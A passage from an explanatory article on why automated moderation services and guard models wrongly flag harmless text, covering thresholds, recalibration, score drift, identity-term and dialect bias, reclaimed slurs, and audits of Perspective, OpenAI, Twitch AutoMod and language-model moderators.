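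Other kinds of recalibration can change decisions at the midpoint. Platt scaling multiplies the raw output by one number and adds another, and the addition can push a text across 0.5. Isotonic regression can also move a text across 0.5. The curves that Vidgen and colleagues fitted to the election tweets turn a score of 0.7 into about 0.2, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer block a tweet that originally scored 0.7.

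Temperature scaling also changes decisions if the threshold is not 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.8 falls to 0.67, so an operator that keeps its threshold at 0.7 will stop blocking that text. Raising the threshold to about 0.845 without scaling the scores would have the same effect.

None of these methods normally moves one text above another in the ranking. If a compliment containing a swear word scores higher than a veiled threat, recalibration will not put it below the threat, so no single threshold can block the threat and spare the compliment. In the election study, recalibration cut the average squared error of the probabilities on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06, but Vidgen and colleagues say it did not make the classifier better at telling toxic tweets from the rest. Recalibration does make a threshold of 0.7 correspond to roughly a 70% probability that a text is toxic, provided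 the operator's traffic resembles the calibration data.

### Choosing the threshold

There is no standard threshold. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range at 0.5 to 0.7. In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw said that most Perspective users, including The New York Times, chose thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9. A GitHub user who asked about Detoxify was told that 0.7 was a good starting point, but that the choice depended on the operator's tolerance for each kind of error.

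A small change in the threshold can make a large difference to how many tweets are blocked. Ivan Lewis, a candidate in the election study, received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten scoring above 0.7.

The table below continues the example of 10,000 texts with 100 violations. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Violations blocked | Acceptable texts blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
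|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 65 | 150 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 30 | 57% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the operator blocks an average of about six acceptable texts per violation. This average understates the over-blocking added by lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, which catches 15 more violations but blocks 345 more acceptable texts, or 23 for each extra violation. An operator might accept that ratio for death threats if a flag only alerts a moderator, but it would be hard to justify for deleting insults.

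An operator needs labelled examples to draw up such a table for its own traffic. Vidgen and colleagues recommend sampling evenly across the range of scores, because a random sample would contain very few high-scoring texts. The operator must then weight each band by how common it is in real traffic, or it will repeat the mistake of the even split. In the election study, a few hundred labels gave a usable curve, and the improvement was slowing by the time there were 1,000. The curve was most uncertain between scores of 0.5 and 0.8, where many operators put their threshold.

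A threshold chosen for one language may not suit another. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. On average, a moderator using the same threshold for both would have acted against four times as many tweets and users in German as in English. Machine translation may have softened some insults, but they also found that German text scored higher than text in other languages across different topics and sources.

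People also want different thresholds. Kumar and colleagues looked for the threshold that best matched what each participant wanted to see. The median was 0.61, and personal thresholds raised average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68. Each participant had rated only 20 comments, though, so some of the gain may come from overfitting.

For 21.6% of the participants, the best threshold was zero, which flags everything. This odd result is partly due to the use of F1, which gives no credit for correctly letting a comment through. An operator that chooses its threshold by maximising F1 can therefore over-block without seeing any sign of a problem in its F1 score.

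### Why providers lean towards caution

OpenAI's *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* explains that moderation systems are tuned to minimise missed harm, and adds, "It's better to catch too much than miss a genuinely unsafe response." In Playground, where developers try out models, a mistaken warning is a small nuisance, and a user who disagrees with it can click a thumbs-down icon beside it. The same tuning does more damage in a customer's product if the software deletes whatever the service flags.

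Jigsaw told VentureBeat that it wanted to reduce false positives at the high thresholds most of its customers used. But Kumar and colleagues concluded from their survey that Perspective seemed to favour false positives over misses. They thought this made it better suited to reordering comments or informing moderators than to outright filtering.

OpenAI's argument is strong where a miss could get somebody hurt, and catching a credible threat may well justify several false alarms. It is much weaker for rudeness, since a missed insult usually does little more than annoy readers. Preferring caution in every category treats a missed insult as seriously as a missed threat, and when violations are as rare as in the example above, most of the harm falls on acceptable texts.

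### When the scores change

Even a carefully chosen threshold can stop working as intended if the provider changes the classifier. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used Perspective to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. They found 11,676 prompts scoring above 0.5, down from 21,744 in the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. The paper gives the drop as 49%, although these counts make it 46%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

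Scores changed most at the top of the scale. The original dataset had 25,000 full sentences scoring 0.75 or more, but only about 5,000 still scored that high after the change. Threat scores shifted more than those for any other attribute, so a separate threat threshold protected an operator from the change no better than a threshold on the general score.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the existing outputs of the 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had been running for less than six months. Twenty-four models changed rank on its main toxicity measure, which is the share of outputs that Perspective scores as toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic. The changes in score were often small (text-curie-001's share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%), and the ranking moved so much partly because many models had similar scores.

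Nobody relabelled the prompts by hand, so the study can't show which version of Perspective was more accurate. The lower scores may mean that Jigsaw had fixed many false positives. Either way, an operator that kept its threshold at 0.5 from 2020 would have been applying a looser policy by 2023 without deciding to. Vidgen and colleagues had understood Jigsaw's normalisation as a way to keep a threshold of 0.8 useful across versions, but on this dataset, at least, it didn't keep the scores steady.

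Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. An operator can do the same with a few hundred comments that its own moderators have labelled. If the false-positive rate on those comments changes, the classifier has changed and the operator needs to review the threshold. Perspective's remaining customers can use such a set to choose a threshold for their next classifier. To compare that classifier's scores with Perspective's, they have to collect Perspective's scores before the service closes on 31 December.

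## Which benign texts moderation services flag

Moving the threshold doesn't change how a classifier ranks texts, so an operator who wants fewer false positives needs to know which harmless texts score high. Most of them share a surface feature with abuse, such as the name of a minority, a dialect, a slur, a swear word or a word for violence. That feature usually appeared with abuse in the training data, so the classifier also gives high scores to harmless texts that contain it. Researchers call this kind of learned association a shortcut.

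### Names of groups

Jigsaw's own researchers were among the first to describe the problem. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early versions of their toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

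0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

A later study of the same data, *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), found that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing the word were toxic. The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 19% for "Muslim" and 9% for "atheist", the last of which is no higher than the rate across all comments.

Most comments containing the word "gay" in these data were labelled toxic, and training rewards any feature that predicts the label, for whatever reason. A classifier could learn to tell an insult from a self-description, but only if the training data contain enough self-descriptions that confusing the two noticeably increases its error. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a short, harmless sentence containing "gay" resembled abuse in both wording and length.

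To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added to the training data 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, matching them to the comments by length. They tested the result on 77,000 sentences built from templates, half of them toxic, in which only the name of the group varied. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, rose from 0.952 to 0.960 on the templates and hardly changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The method takes little effort, but it only corrects for words that someone has already listed.

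In 2020, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reported scores for 198 phrases in three languages. Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 0.32. It gave the same sentence 0.03 with "a French man" instead. Neither would reach a threshold of 0.7, but a sentence introducing the writer's story "as a gay man" scored 0.30 in English, 0.05 in French and 0.71 in German, so a German newspaper using that threshold would have blocked it.

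The name of a person in a sentence can also change its toxicity score. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell developed a test for this that swaps only the name and compares the scores. In an example from *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scores 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scores 0.69. A filter set at 0.7 would block the first sentence and allow the second, although content policies don't distinguish between them.

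### African-American English

With group names, the training labels may be perfectly correct and the harmless examples merely too few. With dialect, the labels themselves are doubtful.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled by type of abuse. A word-based model estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African-American English. Tweets with higher estimates were more often labelled offensive in the set collected by Davidson and colleagues (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the other set (0.35).

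Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on Davidson's tweets wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users. The second classifier wrongly marked tweets as "abusive" at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

The first classifier was more accurate on the dialect, at 94.3% against 87.5%. About 77% of the tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive", and the share was evidently higher among tweets in the dialect, so a classifier that overused the label was usually right. An operator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked best for the people it was over-blocking. The "offensive" label was so common partly because Davidson searched for hate terms, which left out most everyday conversation.

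Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters would label tweets differently if they knew more about the author. Separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in the dialect could offend anyone was 0.55 for the first group and 0.44 for each of the others. Some workers may have been trying not to look prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white. Still, raters gave the same tweets milder labels when they had some idea who wrote them, and a text-only classifier doesn't have that information.

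Perspective showed a similar weakness. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" 0.06, although speakers of the dialect can use the two sentences to mean the same thing. But the first also contains a mild swear word, so it is unclear from this pair how much of the difference was due to dialect.

Dixon's remedy of adding harmless text would only partly solve this problem, because someone would still have to correct the label on any friendly tweet that raters have called offensive.

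### Reclaimed slurs and counter-speech

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur used against them and say it with pride or affection. Meta's rules allow this if the intention is clear, but the word itself is the same as when it is used as an insult.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected ratings from 21 members of the targeted communities on 300 posts, 100 each containing the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (the anti-gay slur). Raters said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. The researchers then compared the share of raters who wanted each post reported with Perspective's identity-attack score.

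For posts with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's scores and the raters' scores was 0.42 when the author was an insider and only 0.14 when the author was an outsider. None of these posts scored below 0.40. Perspective in effect scored every post as if an outsider had written it. This is the safer guess for a classifier trained on text without author information, in which slurs mostly come with abuse. For posts with the b-word, which people now use widely and casually, the gap was slightly smaller for insiders (0.18) than for outsiders (0.22).

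Some of the posts used these words in senses that aren't slurs. The homophobic f-word is also British slang for a cigarette, and Perspective scored a post about smoking twenty of them at once 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would report it. Several posts with the b-word were about dogs.

Moderation services can also flag counter-speech, meaning speech that opposes hate, because people often quote what they are condemning. One post in the collection mimicked people who string slurs together and play at being Nazis, then told them off for talking that way. Perspective's score was 0.62 higher than the share of raters who would report the post if its author was an insider. The posts with the largest gaps often repeated slurs, which suggests that a sentence of disapproval at the end does little to lower the score when five slurs come before it.

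These gaps are probably larger than an operator would see across all posts containing the three words, because Chance and colleagues chose posts that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic or not toxic and left out those in between.

### Friendly swearing

Perspective's score of 0.83 for "holy shit, you are perfect!" makes sense given the Wikipedia data, where 94% of comments labelled obscene were also labelled toxic. A classifier trained on comments like these is likely to treat a swear word as near-proof of toxicity, because few of its training examples are compliments that contain swearing.

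The live-streaming platform Twitch offers streamers AutoMod, a tool that holds back suspect chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it on DynaHate, a dataset written to fool hate-speech classifiers. Nearly 73% of the harmless messages that AutoMod stopped contained profanity. That figure alone doesn't prove that profanity caused the blocks, since the harmless messages that AutoMod let through may also have contained a lot of it.

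A second experiment, on slurs, gives better evidence of what causes AutoMod to block a message. Shukla and colleagues took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, none containing a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of each group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The messages were already hateful before the change, so AutoMod was detecting the slurs.

### Violent words in harmless senses

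In the OpenAI forum thread *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer building a support bot for a Brazilian company reported that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged a customer's message for violence, with a score of 0.356. The message said, in Portuguese, that the time clock had failed to register some employees who clocked in that day. The developer attributed the flag to Portuguese using the same verb for clocking in and for beating somebody up. This is a good guess, but still a guess, because OpenAI doesn't publish the training data. If the verb appears mostly in violent texts and the data contain few Portuguese complaints about time clocks, the classifier would learn to treat the verb as a sign of violence.

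The developer had been blocking everything the service flagged. After this message, the bot blocked only texts with a category score above 0.5. The change lets messages like the customer's through, but it also loosens the filter for every other category, including ones that had caused no trouble.

Another forum user replied that OpenAI's newer model, omni-moderation, flagged the sentence while the older text-only model did not, and suggested running both and blocking only texts that both flag. If each model wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable texts and missed 10% of violations, and their mistakes were independent, this would cut the false-positive rate to 0.04% but raise the miss rate to 19%. Two models from one company probably share many mistakes, so both changes would be smaller.

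A third user found that the newer model gave "respond in the style of the simpsons" a violence score of about 0.35, though no word in the request is violent. Perhaps the model associates the cartoon with its slapstick, much as Azure's filter may have linked the devotional phrase in Al Zabir's sentence with news reports of attacks. These complaints don't show how often such mistakes happen, which would require testing the services on thousands of texts.

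### An audit of five services

In the broadest test of this kind, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. They tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The Microsoft product is different from the filter that blocked Al Zabir's sentence.

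The evaluation used four English datasets, each meant to contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments consists of fairly long news comments, and HateXplain of short, often crude social media posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied prejudice. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and its hateful statements mostly avoid slurs. The table gives the false-positive rate first and the miss rate second.

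| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | HateXplain | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |

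(One entry needs a warning. OpenAI's two rates on ToxiGen imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.)

Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in ToxiGen and 42.3% of those in HateXplain, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and only 20.6% of those in HateXplain. The rates differ because ToxiGen's hateful texts contain few of the words that Perspective associates with abuse, while even the harmless posts in HateXplain contain many. An operator can therefore learn very little from a vendor's single false-positive rate unless the test texts resemble the operator's own.

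Perspective did best on Civil Comments, with error rates of 3.3% and 20.9%. Jigsaw published that dataset, and its own reports of Perspective's performance match the results on Civil Comments but not those on the other three datasets. The service would have worked much better for an operator whose users write like the commenters in Jigsaw's data than for one running a chatroom.

#### The effect of taking the highest score

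Each service returns scores for several categories. Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them, which is the any-category rule from the previous section. The false-positive rates for hate speech may therefore include posts that a service correctly flagged as insults, such as a post that gets a high insult score from Perspective because it calls somebody a loser.

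The choice of categories may have distorted Google's results most. Google's categories include "Religion & belief", "Finance", "Legal" and "Politics", which describe a text's subject rather than abuse. The paper lists all of these among its configurations but doesn't specify which ones counted towards each result. If "Religion & belief" counted, a neutral sentence about Judaism would have correctly scored high in that category and then been recorded as a false positive. That would help explain why Google flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Counting subject categories would also be consistent with the words that contributed most to Google's false positives, which included "Mormon", "Hindu", "Christians" and, on HateXplain, "tax".

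Google's figures may therefore understate how well the service recognises hate, but they are realistic for an operator that blocks on any high score, because its users would have those same texts blocked.

#### Swapping one word

In the audit, Hartmann and colleagues used the word-swap test to separate the effect of a group's name from the rest of the sentence. They paired 34 words for minorities with words for a dominant group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian" and "gay" with "straight". They made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services, while "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36.

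Words for LGBTQ people raised scores in every sample and on every service. "Gay" raised them most, by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label. An increase of 0.24 is enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.3 past a threshold of 0.5. Words for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white", and those for Asian people showed little bias. The differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, presumably because hateful sentences already score close to 1. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

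A classifier trained on data like HateXplain could learn to flag harmless posts that contain any of the 34 words. In HateXplain, 85% of sentences containing one of these words were hateful, and for words about Muslims it was 97%, so the training data would contain almost no harmless posts about Islam.

One weakness of the swap test is that changing one word can change a sentence's meaning. The audit pairs "Being gay is great" with "Being straight is great", though the second might be a jibe. Swapping words in real posts also produced sentences that nobody would write, such as one telling someone that they are "a straight" and should get over themselves.

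Hartmann and colleagues expected Google's service to show a strong bias against Muslims, given its false-positive rates, and were puzzled that swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference. A high score for "Religion & belief" would also explain this, since both words refer to a religion.

#### Which words did it

The third experiment measured how much each word contributed to a mistaken score. It used SHAP, which hides some of the words in a text, gets a new score from the service, and repeats this with other combinations. A word's contribution is the average change in the score when that word is restored.

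In an invented example, a service scores the text "gay wedding" 0.4. It scores the text 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "gay" showing, and 0.1 with only "wedding" showing. Revealing "gay" adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and 0.3 if it is revealed second, so its contribution is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives "wedding" a contribution of −0.05. The two contributions add up to 0.3, the difference between the scores with both words hidden and both showing.

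The method found most of the features described above when applied to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. The leading words in harmless ToxiGen texts that OpenAI flagged were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". Those in Amazon's mistakes on HateXplain included "coward", "porn" and "rats". In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores, so a politely worded attack could pass.

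Two of the researchers then read 928 of the false positives and sorted them by what seemed to have gone wrong. The table shows some of their categories as percentages of each service's mistakes.

| Text that the service flagged | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 18 | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic or event | 16 | 35 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
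| Slur in a non-hateful use | 16 | 5 | 16 | 13 | 23 |
| Swearing in a non-hateful use | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Counter-speech | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Dialect | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Reclaimed slur | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Attack on a group without protection | 4 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

These figures are shares of mistakes, not error rates. Perspective's zero for reclaimed slurs doesn't mean it handled them well, as the n-word posts showed. The mix also reflects the two datasets, which are about hate, so friendly swearing probably makes up a much larger share of false positives in an ordinary chatroom.

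Perspective's small share for neutral mentions may be a delayed benefit of the work that Dixon and colleagues began. Perspective's largest remaining problem was slurs, for which harmless examples are harder to collect.

### When a fair classifier still over-blocks

*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four closed classifiers: OpenAI's, Perspective, Google's and Clarifai's. It used Jigsaw comments about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. All four treated comments about different sexual orientations least equally. OpenAI's was the least fair overall, and Google's the fairest.

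That looks like the reverse of the audit, in which OpenAI showed the least bias in the word swaps and Google had the highest false-positive rates. The measures explain much of the conflict. Achara and Chhabra relied mainly on demographic parity, which compares the share of comments flagged for each group and ignores whether the flags are correct. In symbols, the gap between groups *a* and *b* is

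|P(flag | *a*) − P(flag | *b*)|.

A service that flags 90% of comments for every group has a fairness gap of zero. Google's service marked a larger share of comments as unsafe than the other three did, so it could score well for fairness by flagging every group's comments at a similarly high rate. Achara and Chhabra suggest discounting Google's result, since many of the service's 16 labels may be unrelated to safety. Their baseline, which flags comments at random, is also almost perfectly fair by this measure.

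The measure can also make an accurate service look unfair. If comments about gay people are abusive more often than comments about straight people, a classifier that made no mistakes would flag them more often. Achara and Chhabra tried to allow for this with a second measure, which compares only comments that are similarly positive or negative about their subjects, and OpenAI's service did worst on that too. But the comments still differed in other ways. For an operator worried about over-blocking, the false-positive rate for each group is more useful than either measure, and the word-swap test helps to show whether the group's name causes the false positives.

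All these results are for a threshold of 0.5. Raising it to 0.7 made some services fairer and others less fair, so a service's fairness at one threshold does not predict its fairness at another.

### Twitch's AutoMod

AutoMod holds back the messages it flags, whereas the services in the audit leave that decision to the customer's software. To test it without exposing anyone to abuse, Shukla and colleagues set up streams that only they could see and had chatbots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. Twitch kept banning the bots, and the researchers needed 30 developer accounts to finish.

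With its discrimination and slur filters at their strictest, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages. As with Perspective, the results depended as much on the texts as on the tool. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, whose hateful messages are real posts that express hate indirectly, AutoMod let 94% of those messages through and wrongly blocked 3% of the harmless ones. On DynaHate, it let 59% of the hateful messages through and wrongly blocked 41% of the harmless ones.

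Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive words and phrases, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write sentences that used them in an educational or empowering way. Twitch's AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the mid-level setting, "Some Filtering", which is the study's best-known figure, and 98.5% at the maximum. These results show that once a sentence contains a sensitive phrase, the rest of it hardly affects whether AutoMod blocks it. They don't estimate how much harmless chat Twitch blocks, because the test sentences were not ordinary chat.

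In one of the study's examples, AutoMod held "All LGBTQ people should live freely" under its filter for sexuality, sex or gender. It allowed another message, which contained no word that a filter would need to detect but proposed separate classes for trans students so that they wouldn't disgust the writer.

Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive terms in an empowering sense when the intent is clear, so most of these blocks were mistakes under the company's own policy. Streamers who select maximum filtering have arguably asked for something stricter than the policy, but that argument is weaker for those who select "Some Filtering". Streamers can tell AutoMod to allow a particular phrase, though this also lets through abusive uses of it.

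AutoMod doesn't seem to take the conversation into account either. It stopped 35 of the 100 hateful messages that Shukla and colleagues sent, and it stopped the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages. A human moderator who saw that half the messages in a chat were hateful would probably read the borderline ones differently.

### Are the benchmark labels right?

All of these rates are accurate only if the datasets' labels are correct. When Hartmann and colleagues reread the supposed false positives, they judged 13% of Perspective's, 10% of OpenAI's and 2% to 3% of the other services' to be hateful. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%, depending on the service.

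If 10% of OpenAI's false positives on HateXplain were really hateful, relabelling them would lower its false-positive rate there from 41% to about 39%. Counting all the unsure cases as hateful too would lower it to about 35%. Doubtful labels therefore account for only a small part of the over-blocking on that dataset. The researchers also found the opposite error, judging that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses weren't hateful.

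ToxiGen's labels are less reliable than HateXplain's. Machines generated some of them along with the sentences, and the researchers more often disagreed with ToxiGen's labels or couldn't decide whether they were correct.

The cut-off for calling a post hateful can matter as much as the choice of raters. For SBIC, Shukla and colleagues counted a post as hateful only if it had the highest possible offensiveness score, which meant that every annotator found it offensive. They counted a post that most but not all annotators found offensive as benign. If AutoMod blocked such a post, the study recorded a false positive, though many readers would call the decision correct.

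The labels are least reliable for reclaimed slurs. Chance and colleagues chose raters from the targeted communities, expecting them to understand the words better than outsiders, but the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement on whether a use of the slur was reclaimed (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give) was −0.025 for the n-word, 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Two raters labelled a post saying that certain women wanted "a lemonade moment" differently because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

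These raters came from networks for people who work in AI, and there were only a few for each slur, so they don't represent their communities. Chance and colleagues didn't intend them to. They argue that no panel could represent a community, because people's views of these words depend on their own histories. If that is right, a classifier can't be "accurate" on such posts in the usual sense, and an operator has to decide whose reading to follow. By contrast, anyone who knows the slang can see that the flag on the post about cigarettes is wrong.

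Other apparent mistakes come from a mismatch between categories. In the audit, between 2% and 9% of each service's false positives were attacks on people or groups without a protected characteristic. These are false positives for hate speech, but a forum that bans harassment would want them flagged. If an audit reports only one error rate for "hate", readers can't distinguish these flags from real mistakes.

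### What testers have repeated since

The audit and the fairness study tested OpenAI's older text-only models, and OpenAI has since added omni-moderation. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments in the summer of 2024 with consistent results, but they call the findings a snapshot. The figures above help identify which kinds of text are worth testing, but they are a poor guide to how often today's services misclassify them.

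The most recent evidence concerns reclaimed slurs. In November 2026, *Policy Over Purpose* ran Chance and colleagues' 300 posts through omni-moderation and three guard models, with Perspective for comparison. Omni-moderation often gave reclaimed uses higher hate and harassment scores than the share of raters who found them derogatory, but it scored many derogatory uses of the b-word close to zero for hate. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so these posts don't fairly test its main job, but an operator who used it on a comment section would still get that result.

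Across all the systems in that study, agreement with the raters' majority (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word it was nearly always below zero. Classifier error doesn't fully explain the low agreement, because the raters themselves agreed no better than chance on the n-word, and no system can reliably match a majority that a few different raters might have reversed. WildGuard's result doesn't depend on the labels in the same way, because a system that flags every post is wrong about the reclaimed ones, whichever posts those are.

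*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial child-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. It describes independent evidence on such services as scarce, except for hate speech audits, and scarcer still outside English. According to the vendor's published description of the model, nobody had measured its false-positive rate on benign text.

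## How language models and guard models perform as moderators

A small classifier that has learned to treat "kill" as a sign of violence tends to flag harmless uses of the word too. Language models are trained on enough text to recognise that people also kill weeds, time and computer processes, so they should make fewer of these mistakes. An operator can also give a language model a written policy, though the model may not closely follow changes to it. In recent tests, some models flagged very little harmless text, while others flagged most of it.

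### Opposite mistakes on the same texts

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models and guard models on about 1,400 texts from seven existing safety benchmarks. Roughly half the texts were harmful and half benign. They included statements about minority groups, turns from online conversations and requests to chatbots. One benchmark, Ethics, consisted of short descriptions of moral and immoral actions. Each general model got the same instruction and had to choose option A (flag the text) or option B (don't flag it).

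The main comparison covers six general models, five with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. All six date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Hu added three reference models, including two newer ones from OpenAI. The four guard models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their rates leave out Ethics because guard models aren't built to judge everyday morality.

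| Model | Kind | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reference | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reference | 9.7% | 19.4% |
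| GPT-4.1-mini | Reference | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign texts, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Llama and Mistral flagged a benign text in which the writer described coming out to their parents as the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. OLMo let through a statement with no slurs or swear words that said disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

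Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely in how often they flag benign texts. Gemma-2-9B classified 83% of texts correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 85%, but Gemma flagged nearly five times as large a share of the benign texts.

Some of Llama's over-flagging came from how the answer options were lettered. Hu repeated the test on three of the benchmarks with the letters swapped, so that option A meant leaving the text alone. Llama's false-positive rate fell from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, and from 100% to 42% on Ethics. Llama apparently tends to pick option A, whatever it stands for. OLMo leaned towards option B. On Ethics, swapping the letters raised its false-positive rate from 3% to 73% and cut its miss rate from 80% to 2%. The rates in the table therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and an operator needs to test a model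 with the exact prompt it plans to use.

The reference models did better on benign text. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained further to reason before it answers, flagged 16.5% of the benign texts, compared with 84.8% for the original. OpenAI's two models flagged fewer still, but one missed about a fifth of the harmful texts and the other about a quarter. Hu ran each reference model only once, and none of the three is among the leading models today.

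An operator can reduce mistakes by sending the texts a model is least sure about to a human. Hu measured the error rate on the texts the model still decided alone. When humans took the fifth of texts each model was least confident about, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 7.3%, and Gemma's from 17.3% to 12.6%. Llama's fell only from 46.4% to 43.3%, because it was confident about many of its mistakes. All six general models were overconfident, but correcting this with temperature scaling wouldn't have prevented them from flagging any of the benign texts they got wrong.

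All the texts were in English, and Hu reports no separate error rates for dialects or for the groups mentioned. The test also uses the same "flag" label for requests for help with a crime, insults and immoral acts, so a model's overall rates don't show whether it over-blocks rudeness or mistakes harmless text for threats.

### What a miss costs compared with a false alarm

No model in the table is the best choice for every operator. Hu compares them with a formula for the average cost of a model's mistakes per text:

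R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss.

Here π is the share of harmful texts, FA is the false-alarm (false-positive) rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. R is the resulting weighted error, counted in false alarms.

Suppose 5% of an operator's texts are harmful and the operator considers the two mistakes equally bad, so that π is 0.05 and λ is 1. The costs are then:

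- Gemma-2-9B: 0.95 × 0.272 + 0.05 × 1 × 0.075 ≈ 0.262
- OLMo-2-7B: 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 1 × 0.541 ≈ 0.120

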